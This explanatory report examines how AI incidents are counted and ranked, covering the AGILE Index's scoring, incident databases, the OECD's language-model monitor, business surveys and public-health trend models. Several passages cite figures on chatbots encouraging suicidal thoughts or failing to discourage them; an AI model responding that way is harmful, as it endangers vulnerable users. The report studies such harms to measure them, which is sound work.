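| *Global Index for AI Safety* (2025) | 40 countries, 12 dimensions | Safety laws, institutes and research | Incident count in one dimension |
| AGILE Index 2025 | 40 countries, 43 indicators | AI laws, principles, standards and impact assessments | Incident count in one indicator |

Only two of these indices, the OECD's and the IMF's, come from intergovernmental bodies, and neither appears to count incidents.

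Rankings may omit harm partly because they copy one another. *Global Indicators and AI Policy* (2023) argues that global AI indices overlap in their concepts, share data, and build on earlier ones. It also argues that the rankings draw attention to competition over talent and away from governance and legal frameworks. AGILE, for example, takes its investment figures from Stanford and several other indicators from the World Bank and the United Nations. Reusing data makes an index cheaper to produce, but there are no official incident statistics to reuse.

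### How the AGILE Index counts incidents

The AI Governance International Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) assesses how well countries govern AI. In *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2025) scored 40 countries, up from 14 in the first edition. They work mainly at research institutes in Beijing, and Chinese public funds paid for the project. Their guiding principle is that a country's level of governance should match its level of AI development. The World Economic Forum's *Turning measurement into momentum so agile governance can keep pace with AI* (2025) presents AGILE and similar indices as tools that can help build trust in AI.

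The index has four pillars: AI development, the governance environment, governance instruments such as laws and standards, and the effectiveness of governance. Incidents fall under the governance environment, in a dimension called "AI Risk Exposure". Its only indicator is the number of "AI-related risk cases/incidents" in a country and the ratio of that number to the country's gross domestic product (GDP), so "exposure" here does not mean how much people use AI.

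Zeng and colleagues take the incidents from four collections: the OECD's monitor, the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC Repository and a Chinese project called the AI Governance Observatory. The count covers more than actual harm, since the AIAAIC Repository also records controversies and the AI Incident Database includes near harms. Each incident adds one to the count regardless of severity, whether it is a death or a leaked phone number.

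Turning the count into points takes several steps. The basic formula, which Zeng and colleagues use throughout the index, is:

score = 25 × (value − mean) / standard deviation + 50

The mean and the standard deviation, which is how far countries typically are from the mean, cover all the countries in the index. Zeng and colleagues call the divisor the variance, presumably by mistake, since dividing by the variance would make scores depend on the units. A country at the mean gets 50, a country one standard deviation above it gets 75, and a country two or more above it gets 100, the maximum.

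Raw counts often place many countries near the bottom and a few far above them. Zeng and colleagues therefore standardise the figures in rounds, setting aside some of the scores each time and standardising the rest again. This spreads out countries that would otherwise have almost the same score. They mention both percentiles and quartiles but don't specify how many countries' scores they set aside in each round, so an outsider could not reproduce the results exactly.

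They score the total number of incidents and the ratio of incidents to GDP separately, then average the two scores. They standardise the result for the dimension and subtract it from 100, so more incidents mean fewer points.

This one indicator, AI Risk Exposure, makes up one-eighth of the total score, while no other indicator makes up more than one twenty-fourth. Its weight is high because Zeng and colleagues average the dimensions in each pillar and then average the four pillars, and the governance environment pillar has only two dimensions. By comparison, a country that brings its first comprehensive AI law into force gains 100 points on one of three legislation indicators. Legislation is one of seven dimensions in its pillar, so the country's total score rises by only about 1.2 points.

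The scores are also relative. Zeng and colleagues report that recorded incidents rose by about 4,000 in 2024, or 104%. If the count had doubled in every country and GDP had stayed the same, no country's score would have changed, because the mean and the standard deviation would have doubled too. The count for the United States rose by 80%, less than the total, so its position on this indicator could have improved even though its recorded incidents almost doubled.

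Zeng and colleagues last revised the report on 30 July 2025, and it appears to be the latest edition. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Global AI Governance Index (2026)*, released in Shanghai in July 2026, is a different project.

### How a country can lose points for open reporting

In a hypothetical example, countries A and B each have a GDP of $4 trillion and 400 AI incidents. The databases include 40 of the incidents in A, where few journalists cover technology, and 120 of those in B, where newspapers investigate algorithms and courts publish their files. The reporting probability is therefore 10% in A and 30% in B.

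Suppose the average across all countries is 100 recorded incidents, with a standard deviation of 50. For the ratio, suppose the average is 15 incidents per trillion dollars of GDP, with a standard deviation of 12.5. The example leaves out the repeated rounds and the second standardisation.

| Step | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that occurred | 400 | 400 |
| Incidents in the databases | 40 | 120 |
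| Score for the total | 20 | 60 |
| Incidents per $1 trillion of GDP | 10 | 30 |
| Score for the ratio | 40 | 80 |
| Average of the two scores | 30 | 70 |
| Points after subtraction from 100 | 70 | 30 |

B gets 40 fewer points than A on this dimension, which reduces its total AGILE score by 5 points. Zeng and colleagues put countries with more than 60 points in the top tier and those with 50 to 60 in the second. If the two countries were otherwise identical and A scored 62, B would score 57 and fall into the second tier. B could not make up the difference by passing laws, because even a country that started with no AI laws and adopted every kind that AGILE counts would gain only about 3.6 points.

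B earns some points elsewhere for its free press. The other dimension of the governance environment includes the World Bank's governance indicators, which count media freedom, but only as one element among many, such as cybersecurity and online public services.

The same problem makes AGILE's results hard to interpret. Poorer countries in the index score much lower than richer ones on AI development (24 points against 48) and governance instruments (38 against 58). They score slightly higher on the governance environment (72 against 71), even though most rich countries do better on general governance. Zeng and colleagues attribute this advantage to lower AI risk exposure. People in poorer countries may well suffer fewer AI incidents because they use less AI. But their newspapers may also have fewer reporters to investigate incidents, or the databases may miss what those newspapers publish.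 AGILE's scores would look the same in each case, because a country with no recorded incidents is scored as safe rather than as missing data.

Dividing by GDP does not solve this, because GDP is only loosely related to how much AI people use. The total also counts for half of the indicator, so large countries still lose points for their size.

### The case for counting incidents anyway

Despite these problems, there are good reasons to include incidents in a ranking. Without them, AGILE would have no direct measure of harm, and much of a country's governance score would depend on documents. For example, a country gets 100 points on one indicator for having a national AI strategy and 100 on another if the strategy addresses ethics. All 40 countries have a strategy, so the first indicator can't distinguish between them. If a government writes an excellent strategy and its police then arrest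 innocent people because of faulty facial recognition, a ranking of AI governance should be able to reflect that.

The penalty may also be fair in many cases. If only 10% of incidents reached the databases in both countries, B's 120 recorded incidents would represent 1,200 real ones, three times as many as in A, and B would deserve a lower score. AGILE's penalty is reasonable if countries differ more in how many incidents occur than in the share that gets reported. The index has no data on reporting rates, so it treats every difference in recorded incidents as a difference in risk.

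Zeng and colleagues combine four data sources partly to reduce bias. This helps when one database misses a case that another includes, but it helps less with incidents that never become public, which are unlikely to appear in any of them.

It would be better to compare a country's incident count with its safeguards than to deduct points for incidents alone. Zeng and colleagues justify the deduction by arguing that more incidents make governance more urgent, but that urgency is a reason to make this comparison, which would also fit their principle that governance should match development. The score would then identify countries with many recorded incidents and few safeguards, without penalizing countries with strong safeguards just because their newspapers report incidents thoroughly.

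AGILE could more simply reduce the weight of incidents, as Fattorini and colleagues did when they had limited data on responsible AI. If incidents made up one twenty-fourth of the AGILE score, like the next heaviest indicators, B's loss would fall from 5 points to about 1.7. AGILE could also publish the incident count next to the score but leave it out of the total. Readers would still see that B had three times as many recorded incidents as A, and B's government would have less reason to want fewer incidents reported in newspapers.

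## How do incident databases and surveys arrive at their totals?

The two rankings that count AI incidents take their figures from public collections whose totals differ widely. According to Stanford HAI, the AI Incident Database lists 362 incidents for all of 2025, while the OECD's monitor averaged 326 a month over the six months to January 2026. That is about eleven times the database's monthly rate. Both rely mainly on published reports, but human editors choose the incidents for the database, while language models choose them for the monitor.

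### The AI Incident Database

Sean McGregor began the project in late 2018. McGregor (2026) explains in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that its model was aviation, where investigators record accidents so that others can learn from them.

The process starts with a report, a published source such as a news article, court filing or recall notice. Members of the public can submit reports, and an editor decides whether each one describes an incident already in the database, a new incident or something outside its scope. One incident often has several reports, so the number of reports is easy to confuse with the number of incidents. *Our First 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, a May 2026 presentation from the AI Incident Database, gives the number of reports. Incident numbering had reached only about 1,500 by then.

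In their guide, Atherton and McGregor ask editors five questions about each submission:

- Is there a specific event?
- Is there an identifiable AI system?
- Did the system help cause the event?
- Was there harm, or a credible near harm?
- Is the evidence adequate?

The third question editors ask is whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without AI. If a company collects data on its staff to train an AI model, and the data leak because someone misconfigured the access controls, the leak doesn't count. AI was the reason for collecting the data but played no part in exposing it.

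The threshold for harm is fairly low. An unjustified account suspension can qualify, and so can a court filing with invented citations that the lawyers later corrected. A chatbot outage that annoys thousands of people does not qualify unless it has a serious consequence, such as interrupting emergency care. Editors also normally leave out errors that never get beyond testing. These rules change over time, so an event that editors would accept today may not have qualified five years ago, or the reverse. The AI Incident Database describes its criteria as "adaptive", and Atherton and McGregor issued a much longer version of the guide in October 2026.

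An event that meets the criteria for inclusion usually counts as one incident, whatever its size. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) lists two Florida households that scammers targeted with fake pictures of their missing dogs, and each household counts as a separate incident. Discord's automated moderation system reportedly banned more than 8,000 users by mistake, which also counts as one incident. Editors may also record both a whole disinformation campaign and a notable part of it, so that the same harm appears twice.

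For some kinds of harm, incidents vary greatly in size. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, used a language model to search the database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found two matching incidents in 2024 and 12 in 2025. They estimate that the two incidents covered two conversations, while the 12 covered between 10,014 and 110,025. Three of the 12 were composite accounts, including one based on figures that OpenAI had released about its users. Another three were reports of safety tests, which editors following the current guide would normally exclude. The sixfold rise in incidents is therefore almost useless as an estimate of how many more people were affected.

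### Why the database's totals keep changing

Stanford HAI reports 362 incidents for 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024. The yearly total stayed below 100 until 2022. Each incident counts toward the year it happened, so the series can start in 2012, eight years before the database opened.

Editors often enter an event months or years after it happened. Of the 148 incidents they added between May and July 2026, at least 37 are dated 2025, which alone would raise that year's total by about a tenth. Others date from 2020 through 2024. Stanford HAI warns that the figures for past years change and may not match the database's latest ones.

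The totals also depend on where editors look. After reading about AI-generated videos in Kosovo's election, Atherton searched the local press for earlier cases that foreign media had missed. At least 15 of the 148 new incidents concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton cautions that such clusters partly reflect what the editors researched in those months. In an earlier roundup, Atherton counted 108 new incidents for November 2025 to January 2026. The later batch had 40 more, and the work on Kosovo accounts for more than a third of that difference.

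Despite this, Stanford HAI uses the database as its main source on incidents because it considers the database reliable and its records stable. Human review, in its view, produces better records, but it is slow. Coverage favours English-language media and highly visible incidents, so less accessible regions may be covered less well. Atherton and McGregor expect wealthy countries, prominent companies and spectacular events to be overrepresented, and harms inside private organisations to be underrepresented. They also advise against using the counts to compare safety without a defensible measure of exposure, but AGILE uses the counts to compare countries.

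### The OECD's news monitor

The OECD's monitor is faster and covers more languages. Its raw material comes from Event Registry, a news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups articles about the same happening into an "event". The OECD's method, as it stood in September 2025, then had five steps:

1. Software retrieves events that Event Registry has tagged with an AI topic, such as facial recognition or self-driving cars. There are about 1,000 a day.
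2. Two language models classify each event from a summary. The smaller one, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, discards events that seem irrelevant. The larger one, GPT-4o, sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
3. The models classify the individual articles in the same way, and the event takes the most common label. If the summary suggested an incident but two of its three articles describe a hazard, the event becomes a hazard.
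4. A third model, o3-mini, reads the top three articles and generates a title, a summary and details such as the country, the type of harm and its severity.
5. Software finds the ten existing entries that most resemble the new one, and o3-mini decides whether they belong together.

None of these steps involves a human editor. Because GPT-4o mini filters the events first, GPT-4o can remove an event that GPT-4o mini kept by mistake, but it can't restore one that GPT-4o mini discarded.

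The fifth step is meant to prevent double counting, but the monitor only adds articles to an event for four days. The OECD acknowledges that later articles are likely to appear as a separate event. In September 2026, for example, the monitor listed Iowa's plan for spending a legal settlement with Meta as an incident, because the settlement concerned alleged harm to teenagers from the company's platforms. Editors at the AI Incident Database would normally attach such a settlement to the original incident as a response.

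The classifications can be questionable too. A February 2026 entry on the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* covers Ford's recall of about 4.4 million vehicles over a software fault that could disable trailer lights and brakes. The monitor labels the recall an incident, although its generated explanation mentions only a greater risk of accidents, which would make it a hazard under the OECD's definitions. Two entries from the same day describe South Korea's efforts against AI-generated fake news before its local elections. One is labeled a hazard and the other an incident, possibly because only the second mentions arrests, but a reader could reasonably see them as one story.

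The hazard category is broader still. The monitor counted Abu Dhabi's supervised trials of self-driving vehicles as a hazard, though nothing had gone wrong. In September 2026, the OECD's list of hazards included two entries from the same day about slowing the development of advanced AI. In one, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to slow it, and in the other, they and Elon Musk called for a slowdown. The monitor's combined total therefore includes warnings about AI, and even promises to make it safer, along with injuries and frauds.

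Stanford HAI avoids this by selecting incidents only. Its monthly series peaks at 435 in January 2026. But the series starts in 2020, and in November 2024 the OECD changed its method, replacing older machine-learning techniques with language models. This created a series break, which means that figures from before and after the change are not comparable. In September 2025 the OECD was reclassifying its older entries with the new method. Until it finishes, comparing 2023 with 2025, for example, mixes two ways of counting.

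### Ten a day or thirty?

The OECD's methodology page gives two different figures for how many incidents or hazards the monitor detects a day. One is around 10, from about 1,000 events, and the other is an average of 30. The OECD does not explain the difference.

The running total on the monitor's public page offers a rough check. It rose from about 13,664 incidents and hazards in late February 2026 to about 17,629 in mid-September, an average of 20 a day. When the newest entry was only two days later, the total on the OECD's page had fallen by 581 to about 17,048, which lowers the average to 17 a day. Reclassified or merged entries could explain the drop, and they make any average calculated this way approximate, but neither result is close to 10 or 30 a day.

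Small classification errors could produce differences this large. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 daily events are true incidents, and the models identify all of them but also misclassify a few of the other 990 as incidents. The false-positive rate is the share of those 990 that the models misclassify.

| False-positive rate | True incidents | False incidents | Published total | Share that is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
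| 0.1% | 10 | 1 | 11 | 9% |
| 1% | 10 | 10 | 20 | 50% |
| 2% | 10 | 20 | 30 | 67% |

Even when the models wrongly accept only 1% of irrelevant events, half of the published incidents are false, because irrelevant events are so much more common than real ones. If the OECD improved its models and this rate fell from 2% to 1%, the published total would drop by a third even if the number of real incidents stayed the same.

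Screening events with two models in a row reduces false positives. If the first wrongly passes 5% of irrelevant events and the second wrongly accepts a fifth of those, the combined false-positive rate is 1%. However, the two models may make the same mistakes, for example when a dramatic headline misleads both, and the second would then catch fewer errors than its general accuracy suggests. Stricter models would also reject some true incidents, so a low false-positive rate does not guarantee an accurate total.

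These rates are hypothetical. The OECD's methodology page does not give an error rate, and estimating one would require people to check a sample of entries. False positives are less of a problem for the AI Incident Database because most of its candidates are reports that somebody thought worth submitting. If half of 100 submissions are true incidents, a 1% false-positive rate adds an average of half an incident to the total, rather than ten.

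### AIAAIC and the MIT AI Incident Tracker

The AIAAIC Repository is a third collection of public reports. Its name stands for "AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies", so it covers software that may not be AI and disputes that may not involve harm. According to *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026), the repository's classification of harms draws on more than 2,000 cases and includes harm to people who never used the system. A tenant rejected by a landlord's screening software would be one example.

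Popchanovska and colleagues combined 9,705 entries from AIAAIC, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor to study how organisations respond to AI failures. The combined set suits that purpose, but its total can count the same incident more than once because a widely reported case can appear in all three collections.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker draws its incidents from the AI Incident Database. MIT's researchers run a language model over the database's reports to classify each incident, suggest possible causes and score the severity of its harm in 10 categories. The tracker therefore has the same gaps as the database, and if both show more fraud, that is only one piece of evidence. The severity scores add information that a plain total lacks, but a model produces them from news reports. A similar classification tool still misclassifies some incidents, as its developers acknowledge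 on the AI Incident Database's website.

### Asking organisations about their incidents

A survey can find incidents that never reached the news. Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey asked business leaders in several regions about AI incidents in 2024 and again in 2025. In both years, 8% said that their organisation had experienced at least one. The share who didn't know rose from 3% to 5%. Among the organisations with incidents, the numbers changed as follows:

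| Incidents in the organisation | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 42% | 29% |
| 3–5 | 30% | 50% |
| 6–9 | 13% | 13% |
| 10 or more | 11% | 8% |
| Unknown | 5% | 0% |

Stanford HAI reads this as an increase in the number of incidents, but the published figures are not enough to determine whether the total rose. The share of organisations in the 3–5 group rose from 30% to 50%, while the share with 10 or more fell, and those organisations contribute the most incidents each. An estimate that uses the middle of each range, leaves out the unknowns and assumes 12 incidents for each organisation in the top group gives an average of about 4.3 in 2024 and 4.4 in 2025. If organisations in the top group had more than about 14 each, the average fell.

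The groups are also small. For every 1,000 organisations surveyed, only 80 had incidents, so the move from 30% to 50% is a difference of 16 organisations. Respondents may also have become better at noticing incidents, or more willing to admit them. In 2025, a quarter of organisations said their responsible AI policies had reduced the number of incidents, up from 17% the year before.

Even so, the survey suggests that the press misses many incidents. At an average of 4.3 each, those 80 organisations would have had about 340 incidents in a year, nearly as many as the AI Incident Database lists for the entire world in 2025. Managers may have counted minor problems that an editor would reject, which would explain some of the gap, although the AI Index pairs the survey with the OECD's definition of an incident.

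The survey also misses some incidents, because it had no respondents in China and managers can report only what they know about. Scams by criminals using AI, the largest group in Atherton's mid-2026 batch, would not show up unless a surveyed organisation was a victim.

### Who runs and funds the counts

The AI Incident Database belongs to the Responsible AI Collaborative, which McGregor directs. In January 2026, McGregor wrote in *Funding the AIID* (2026) that the database had always had a tight budget and that hosting costs had jumped the month before. It was asking for donations and seeking sponsors among companies that sell governance, risk and compliance services, starting with a one-year trial led by one such company, Trustible. Sponsors were to receive early access to data and direct input into the database's development. Sponsorship may keep the database running, but these companies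 benefit when their customers worry about AI incidents, so outsiders may want to know how much influence sponsors have over what counts as an incident.

McGregor had hoped that companies and governments would contribute their own incidents. But companies fear that people who sue them could obtain the records, so the database still depends largely on what others publish.

Such weaknesses are common in the field. CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, which drew on a 2024 study of five databases including AIAAIC, found that they relied mainly on reports from citizens, volunteers to enter data, and irregular donations. The MIT tracker is a university project, and the organisational survey comes from a university and a consultancy. However good their methods, none of these can be an official indicator, because no government or intergovernmental body publishes them. McGregor has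 called the AI Incident Database "an official dataset" because central banks and intergovernmental organisations rely on it, but their use of it doesn't make it an official publication.

A group of experts convened by the OECD started the OECD's monitor with support from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, a private charity. The monitor's count of incidents alone, which Stanford HAI extracted, is the closest to an official indicator among these sources because it has an official publisher and daily updates.

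It still does not meet the other two conditions. It does not reliably record harm that occurred, because some of its "incidents" are risks, like the Ford recall. Its stated method is also incomplete. The explanations attached to recent entries use categories, such as "complementary information" and "beneficial use", that do not appear in the September 2025 description, and the public page does not explain the sudden fall in the total.

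The OECD does not present the monitor as official statistics either, and it asks readers on the monitor's page not to report the contents as the official views of the OECD or its members. In February 2026, the OECD described it as an automated monitor of incidents and hazards from public sources. By September, the OECD was calling it a "media discourse monitor", still in beta. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an OECD working paper from February 2026, uses the data to track which themes receive a growing or shrinking share of coverage. On another page, *AI Incidents*, the OECD writes that efforts to compile "accurate and comparable indicators" are still under way.

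## Does a rising incident count show that AI is becoming more dangerous?

A rising count doesn't show this by itself. The count also rises when people use AI more, or when databases pick up a larger share of the harm. The three factors multiply:

recorded incidents = exposure × incident rate × reporting probability

Suppose hospitals use AI software to write up 10 million consultations a year, and 20 in every million write-ups contain an error that harms a patient. That makes 200 incidents a year. If one in ten reaches a public database, the database lists 20.

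The next year, use doubles, and greater newspaper interest raises the reporting probability from 10% to 15%. The database now lists 60 incidents, three times as many, although each consultation is as safe as before. The count can also stay the same while consultations become less safe. If use had instead stayed the same and the error rate had doubled, but newspapers had lost interest and reported half as large a share of incidents, the database would have listed 20 again.

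| | Starting year | Count triples, rate unchanged | Count flat, rate doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations | 10 million | 20 million | 10 million |
| Harmful errors per million | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Patients harmed | 200 | 400 | 400 |
| Reporting probability | 10% | 15% | 5% |
| Recorded incidents | 20 | 60 | 20 |

In each of the later years, the software harms 400 patients, twice as many as at the start. "More dangerous" can mean more harm per use or more harm in total, and a health minister has reason to care about both. The recorded count is a poor measure of either here.

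The share of incidents that enter a public database can rise by half without any dramatic change. Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that an incident must pass to get in. The harm must be detectable, someone must recognise AI's part in it, a record must survive, and the record must reach a person who reports it. The database must then find the report and judge it to be within scope. About 12% of incidents get through all six filters if 70% pass each one, and about 18% get through if 75% do.

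Better data collection can raise a count too. The OECD is developing a way for outsiders to submit incidents to its monitor, and it plans to add court rulings and decisions by regulators. These changes would make the record more complete, but they would also raise the total even if harm stayed the same.

### The OECD's rising count and falling share

The monthly count of incidents and hazards that Cormann quoted in India rose about 3.5-fold between 2022 and 2025, from 92 to 324. He called the rise dramatic, according to Digital Watch, but did not compare it with the growth in AI use.

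The result of such a comparison depends heavily on the measure of use. OECD's *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* puts the share of firms using AI at 8.7% in 2023 and 20.2% in 2025, about a 2.3-fold increase. Over roughly the same two years, ChatGPT's weekly users grew about sixfold, from 140 million to 850 million, according to figures Mengesha and colleagues collected. Assuming the probability that an incident is reported didn't change, incidents per unit of use rose by about half if use grew as fast as adoption by firms, but fell by about 40% if it grew as fast as ChatGPT's user base.

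Neither result is reliable, because both measures of use cover a shorter period than the monitor's figures, which also have a series break in November 2024. Still, the same incident count can support opposite conclusions about whether AI became more dangerous.

The OECD has also compared incidents with total AI news. In May 2026, it wrote on *AIM*, the monitor's public page, that incidents seemed to be getting more media attention but had "actually gone down as a share of all AI news". In January, the monitor's team had described the share as stable. The difference is small and may come from the periods covered or from the OECD's reclassification of older entries.

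A flat or falling share sounds reassuring, but its meaning depends on why AI news grew. Suppose the number of AI stories doubles and the number of recorded incidents doubles with it. There are at least three possible explanations:

- News volume follows use. People use AI twice as much, and the incident rate and the reporting probability are unchanged.
- News volume follows journalists' interest. Each incident is twice as likely to appear in the press, so the true number of incidents is unchanged. If people are also using AI more, the rate has fallen.
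- The extra stories are about share prices and data centres. They reflect neither use nor interest in harm, and the incident rate may have doubled.

The volume of AI news probably doesn't closely follow how much people use AI. Newspapers cover what is new, so they rarely report on routine use, such as an accountant working with the same AI tool for years. A product launch can generate hundreds of stories before anyone has used the product.

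### Attention can move without risk

In a paper on trends in media-reported incidents, published on 10 February 2026, the OECD sorted the monitor's media reports into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. It found that some themes were taking up a growing share of the coverage, some were taking up a shrinking share, and others came and went.

Because these are shares, a theme's share can fall even if its number of incidents rises. If privacy stories went from 30 out of 100 to 45 out of 300, their share would halve even though their number had risen by half.

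Before 2023, self-driving cars, facial recognition and content moderation were among the systems that appeared most often in the AI Incident Database, according to Booth's *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (2026). Since then, incidents involving deepfake video have outnumbered all three combined. Over a similar period, self-driving car crash reports to the American road safety regulator almost doubled between 2024 and 2025, while crashes per mile fell, according to Mengesha and colleagues. The cars' smaller share of the database doesn't reflect either change, and isn't evidence that they have become a smaller problem, because it depends on how many deepfakes the press reports.

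Direct measures of use avoid this problem. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, combines numbers of users, spending and the volume of text that models process into an index of use. It finds that use is rising substantially faster than incidents, which is some evidence that the incident rate is falling. However, the incident index mixes actual harm with lawsuits and with misuse that companies blocked, and the paper calls it very noisy. The volume of text can also rise because each task takes more of it, even if the number of tasks that could go wrong stays the same.

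### A model from public health

Epidemiologists have a similar problem, because confirmed cases of a disease rise both when more people fall ill and when more people get tested. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapts epidemiological methods to AI incidents.

They saw a need for this partly because of how the press had used the AI Incident Database. In early 2026, a post on the database's blog described deepfake-enabled fraud as "now a default business model". Four days later, the Guardian ran an article headlined "Deepfake fraud taking place on an industrial scale, study finds".

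The model places each kind of incident in one of six phases rather than estimating an exact rate. In the earliest phase, there is no evidence that the incident occurs. In the next two, it is rare or expanding rapidly. In the two "endemic" phases, it persists at a steady level, either with or without effective controls. In the last phase, it is rare because controls work. Abraham and colleagues tried the model on 75 self-driving car incidents and 296 deepfake incidents from the AI Incident Database.

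The model adjusts for reporting delay because counts for recent months are always too low at first. Reports about self-driving incidents appeared an average of 170 days after the event. For deepfakes since 2021, the median delay was one day, and about 98% of incidents surfaced within four months. The model uses past delays to estimate how many incidents are still missing, a technique called nowcasting. For example, if a fifth of a month's incidents usually surface by the end of that month, and four have surfaced by then, the model estimates that there were 20. This only works if delays stay similar. If journalists start reporting incidents faster, the model will overestimate recent incidents and show a false surge.

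The model uses the miles that self-driving cars drove in California as its measure of exposure. Nobody knows how many deepfakes people make, so Abraham and colleagues used the number of stars, a kind of bookmark, that eight deepfake programs had received on the software site GitHub. Each star loses half its weight every two years.

The third adjustment is for media attention. Abraham and colleagues applied it only to deepfakes, using the number of Google searches for the word "deepfake". They combined it with the other information in a regression:

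log(expected incidents) = a + b₁ × time + b₂ × time² + b₃ × searches + log(exposure)

The last term means that if exposure doubles and nothing else changes, the predicted number of incidents also doubles. When searches were one standard deviation higher, the predicted number was 88% higher. This effect is large but not statistically significant (p = 0.12), so it doesn't establish how much attention inflates the count.

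### How well the public-health model worked

Self-driving cars provide a good test because California requires companies to report collisions within ten days, whether or not the press covers them. Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025. The database peaked at four incidents a month, and the state reports at 22 collisions. The correlation between the two monthly series was 0.12, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. Allowing for delays of up to six months raised it to 0.20 at best, which was not statistically significant.

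The phases also matched poorly. The model assigned the two series to the same phase in about 15% of months, compared with about 10% expected by chance.

The two sources can move in opposite directions. In October 2023, Cruise suspended its driverless cars after one of them dragged a pedestrian. In the months after the suspension, Cruise's collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none, while the number of incidents in the AI Incident Database rose slightly.

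Between December 2020 and November 2024, the number of incidents in the database was roughly flat, but incidents per million miles driven drifted down. The decline was not statistically significant (p = 0.27), and the mileage data covered only California, though some of the incidents happened elsewhere.

Abraham and colleagues conclude that the model can't determine phases by itself and should inform a panel of experts. To show how this might work, they read the database's reports on self-driving cars and picked out three turning points, including Cruise's launch and its withdrawal. They did this without the state's collision data, but they presumably knew how events had turned out. They also assumed that companies rarely make their cars more dangerous, so the number of incidents depends mostly on miles driven. That assumption is plausible, but a panel that started from it would be assuming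 much of the answer to whether the cars were becoming more dangerous.

For deepfakes, the model detected a lasting change in March 2022, before the raw count surged in 2023. The adjusted figure then stayed above its earlier level for 43 months, until the data ended in September 2025. Abraham and colleagues still found a shift from a quiet period to a persistently higher level when they changed several of the model's settings, though the date of the shift moved by up to six months.

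The adjusted figure is harder to interpret. Abraham and colleagues call it "excess risk" and calculate it by comparing the recorded incidents with the number the regression predicts. But the regression includes time, so its predictions follow any steady trend. If the rate of deepfake fraud doubled every year, the predicted rate would double too, and excess risk would stay near zero. The figure is therefore better for detecting sudden changes than for showing whether risk is rising in the long run.

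The result also depends on using GitHub stars to measure exposure. The database recorded an average of 13 deepfake incidents a month between February and September 2025, more than in any earlier period. In a more detailed version of the analysis, the adjusted risk for those months is close to its historical average because the programs had gained so many stars. Abraham and colleagues leave open whether the risk really returned to normal or the measure of exposure grew faster than the incidents. Stars are a weak measure because they come mostly from people who follow software projects. If a scammer makes a fake video with a commercial app, the fraud can add to the incident count without adding to measured exposure.

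The main analysis also leaves out severity, so an academic demonstration video counts as much as a fraud that costs its victims millions. When Abraham and colleagues weighted the self-driving incidents by severity, the weighted series rose slightly while the plain count stayed flat, but the rise was not statistically significant. The severity ratings came from a data field about national security impact, and none of the fatal crashes was in the top category.

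### Defining the harm before counting it

A rising count is hard to interpret partly because "AI incidents" involve many kinds of systems with no common measure of exposure. Miles driven, for example, works for cars but not for chatbots. Sidhu and colleagues write that analysing incidents across a whole population requires a common classification and reporting system, neither of which AI has. Mengesha and colleagues, whose paper shares three authors with the public-health paper, suggest starting with one narrowly defined harm at a time.

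Their framework is called SORT, for subject, opportunity, risk event and timeframe. The analyst has to specify who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which event counts as harm and over what period. One of their examples covers conversations in which Americans seek support from a chatbot for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The question is in how many of these conversations per year the chatbot encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them. The analyst therefore needs two numbers, the number of conversations in which users seek this support (exposure) and the number in which the chatbot responds badly (harm).

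The analyst then estimates both numbers for two periods and classifies the result:

| | Harm per use rises | Harm per use falls |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure rises | Escalating | Mitigating |
| Exposure falls | Concentrating | Receding |

If the evidence is too weak to establish either trend, the answer is "unclassifiable".

For the question about chatbots, Mengesha and colleagues used OpenAI's statement that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They applied this percentage to their estimate of how many people in the United States used a chatbot each week. They also took the share of bad responses from OpenAI's figures, which they read as about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

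| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with a bad response | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Share with a bad response | 60% | 33% | × 0.55 |

The matching incidents in the AI Incident Database rose sixfold over the same period. By this estimate, the number of harmful conversations rose much less, and the risk of harm per conversation fell. The framework therefore classifies the harm as "mitigating", even though there were about 1.6 million more harmful conversations.

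This is more informative than the database's count, but the improvement rests entirely on OpenAI's assessment of its own models. Mengesha and colleagues assumed that other companies' chatbots improved at the same pace, including companion apps that are popular with teenagers and tend to agree with their users. When they varied the estimates to reflect uncertainty, "mitigating" received a weight of 59%, "unclassifiable" 32% and "escalating" 10%.

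Three of the five questions examined in detail were judged unclassifiable. One concerns deepfake investment scams. The FBI received about 48,000 complaints of investment fraud in 2024 and 73,000 in 2025, but only the 2025 report gives the number that mentioned AI. Nobody counts the people who saw a fake video and ignored it, so there is no good measure of exposure. The same problem affects most deliberate misuse, because attackers don't disclose their attempts and few people report the ones that fail.

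### What raw counts can still show

Raw counts remain useful for finding new kinds of harm, because showing that something has happened for the first time doesn't require a denominator. Booth reports that incidents arising from people's interactions with chatbots, including delusions, increased in 2025, while reports of AI-generated misinformation and of discrimination decreased. The reports of delusions alerted people to a harm that few had been looking for. The decrease in reports of misinformation is harder to interpret, since fake news stories may have become so common that news outlets no longer report on them.

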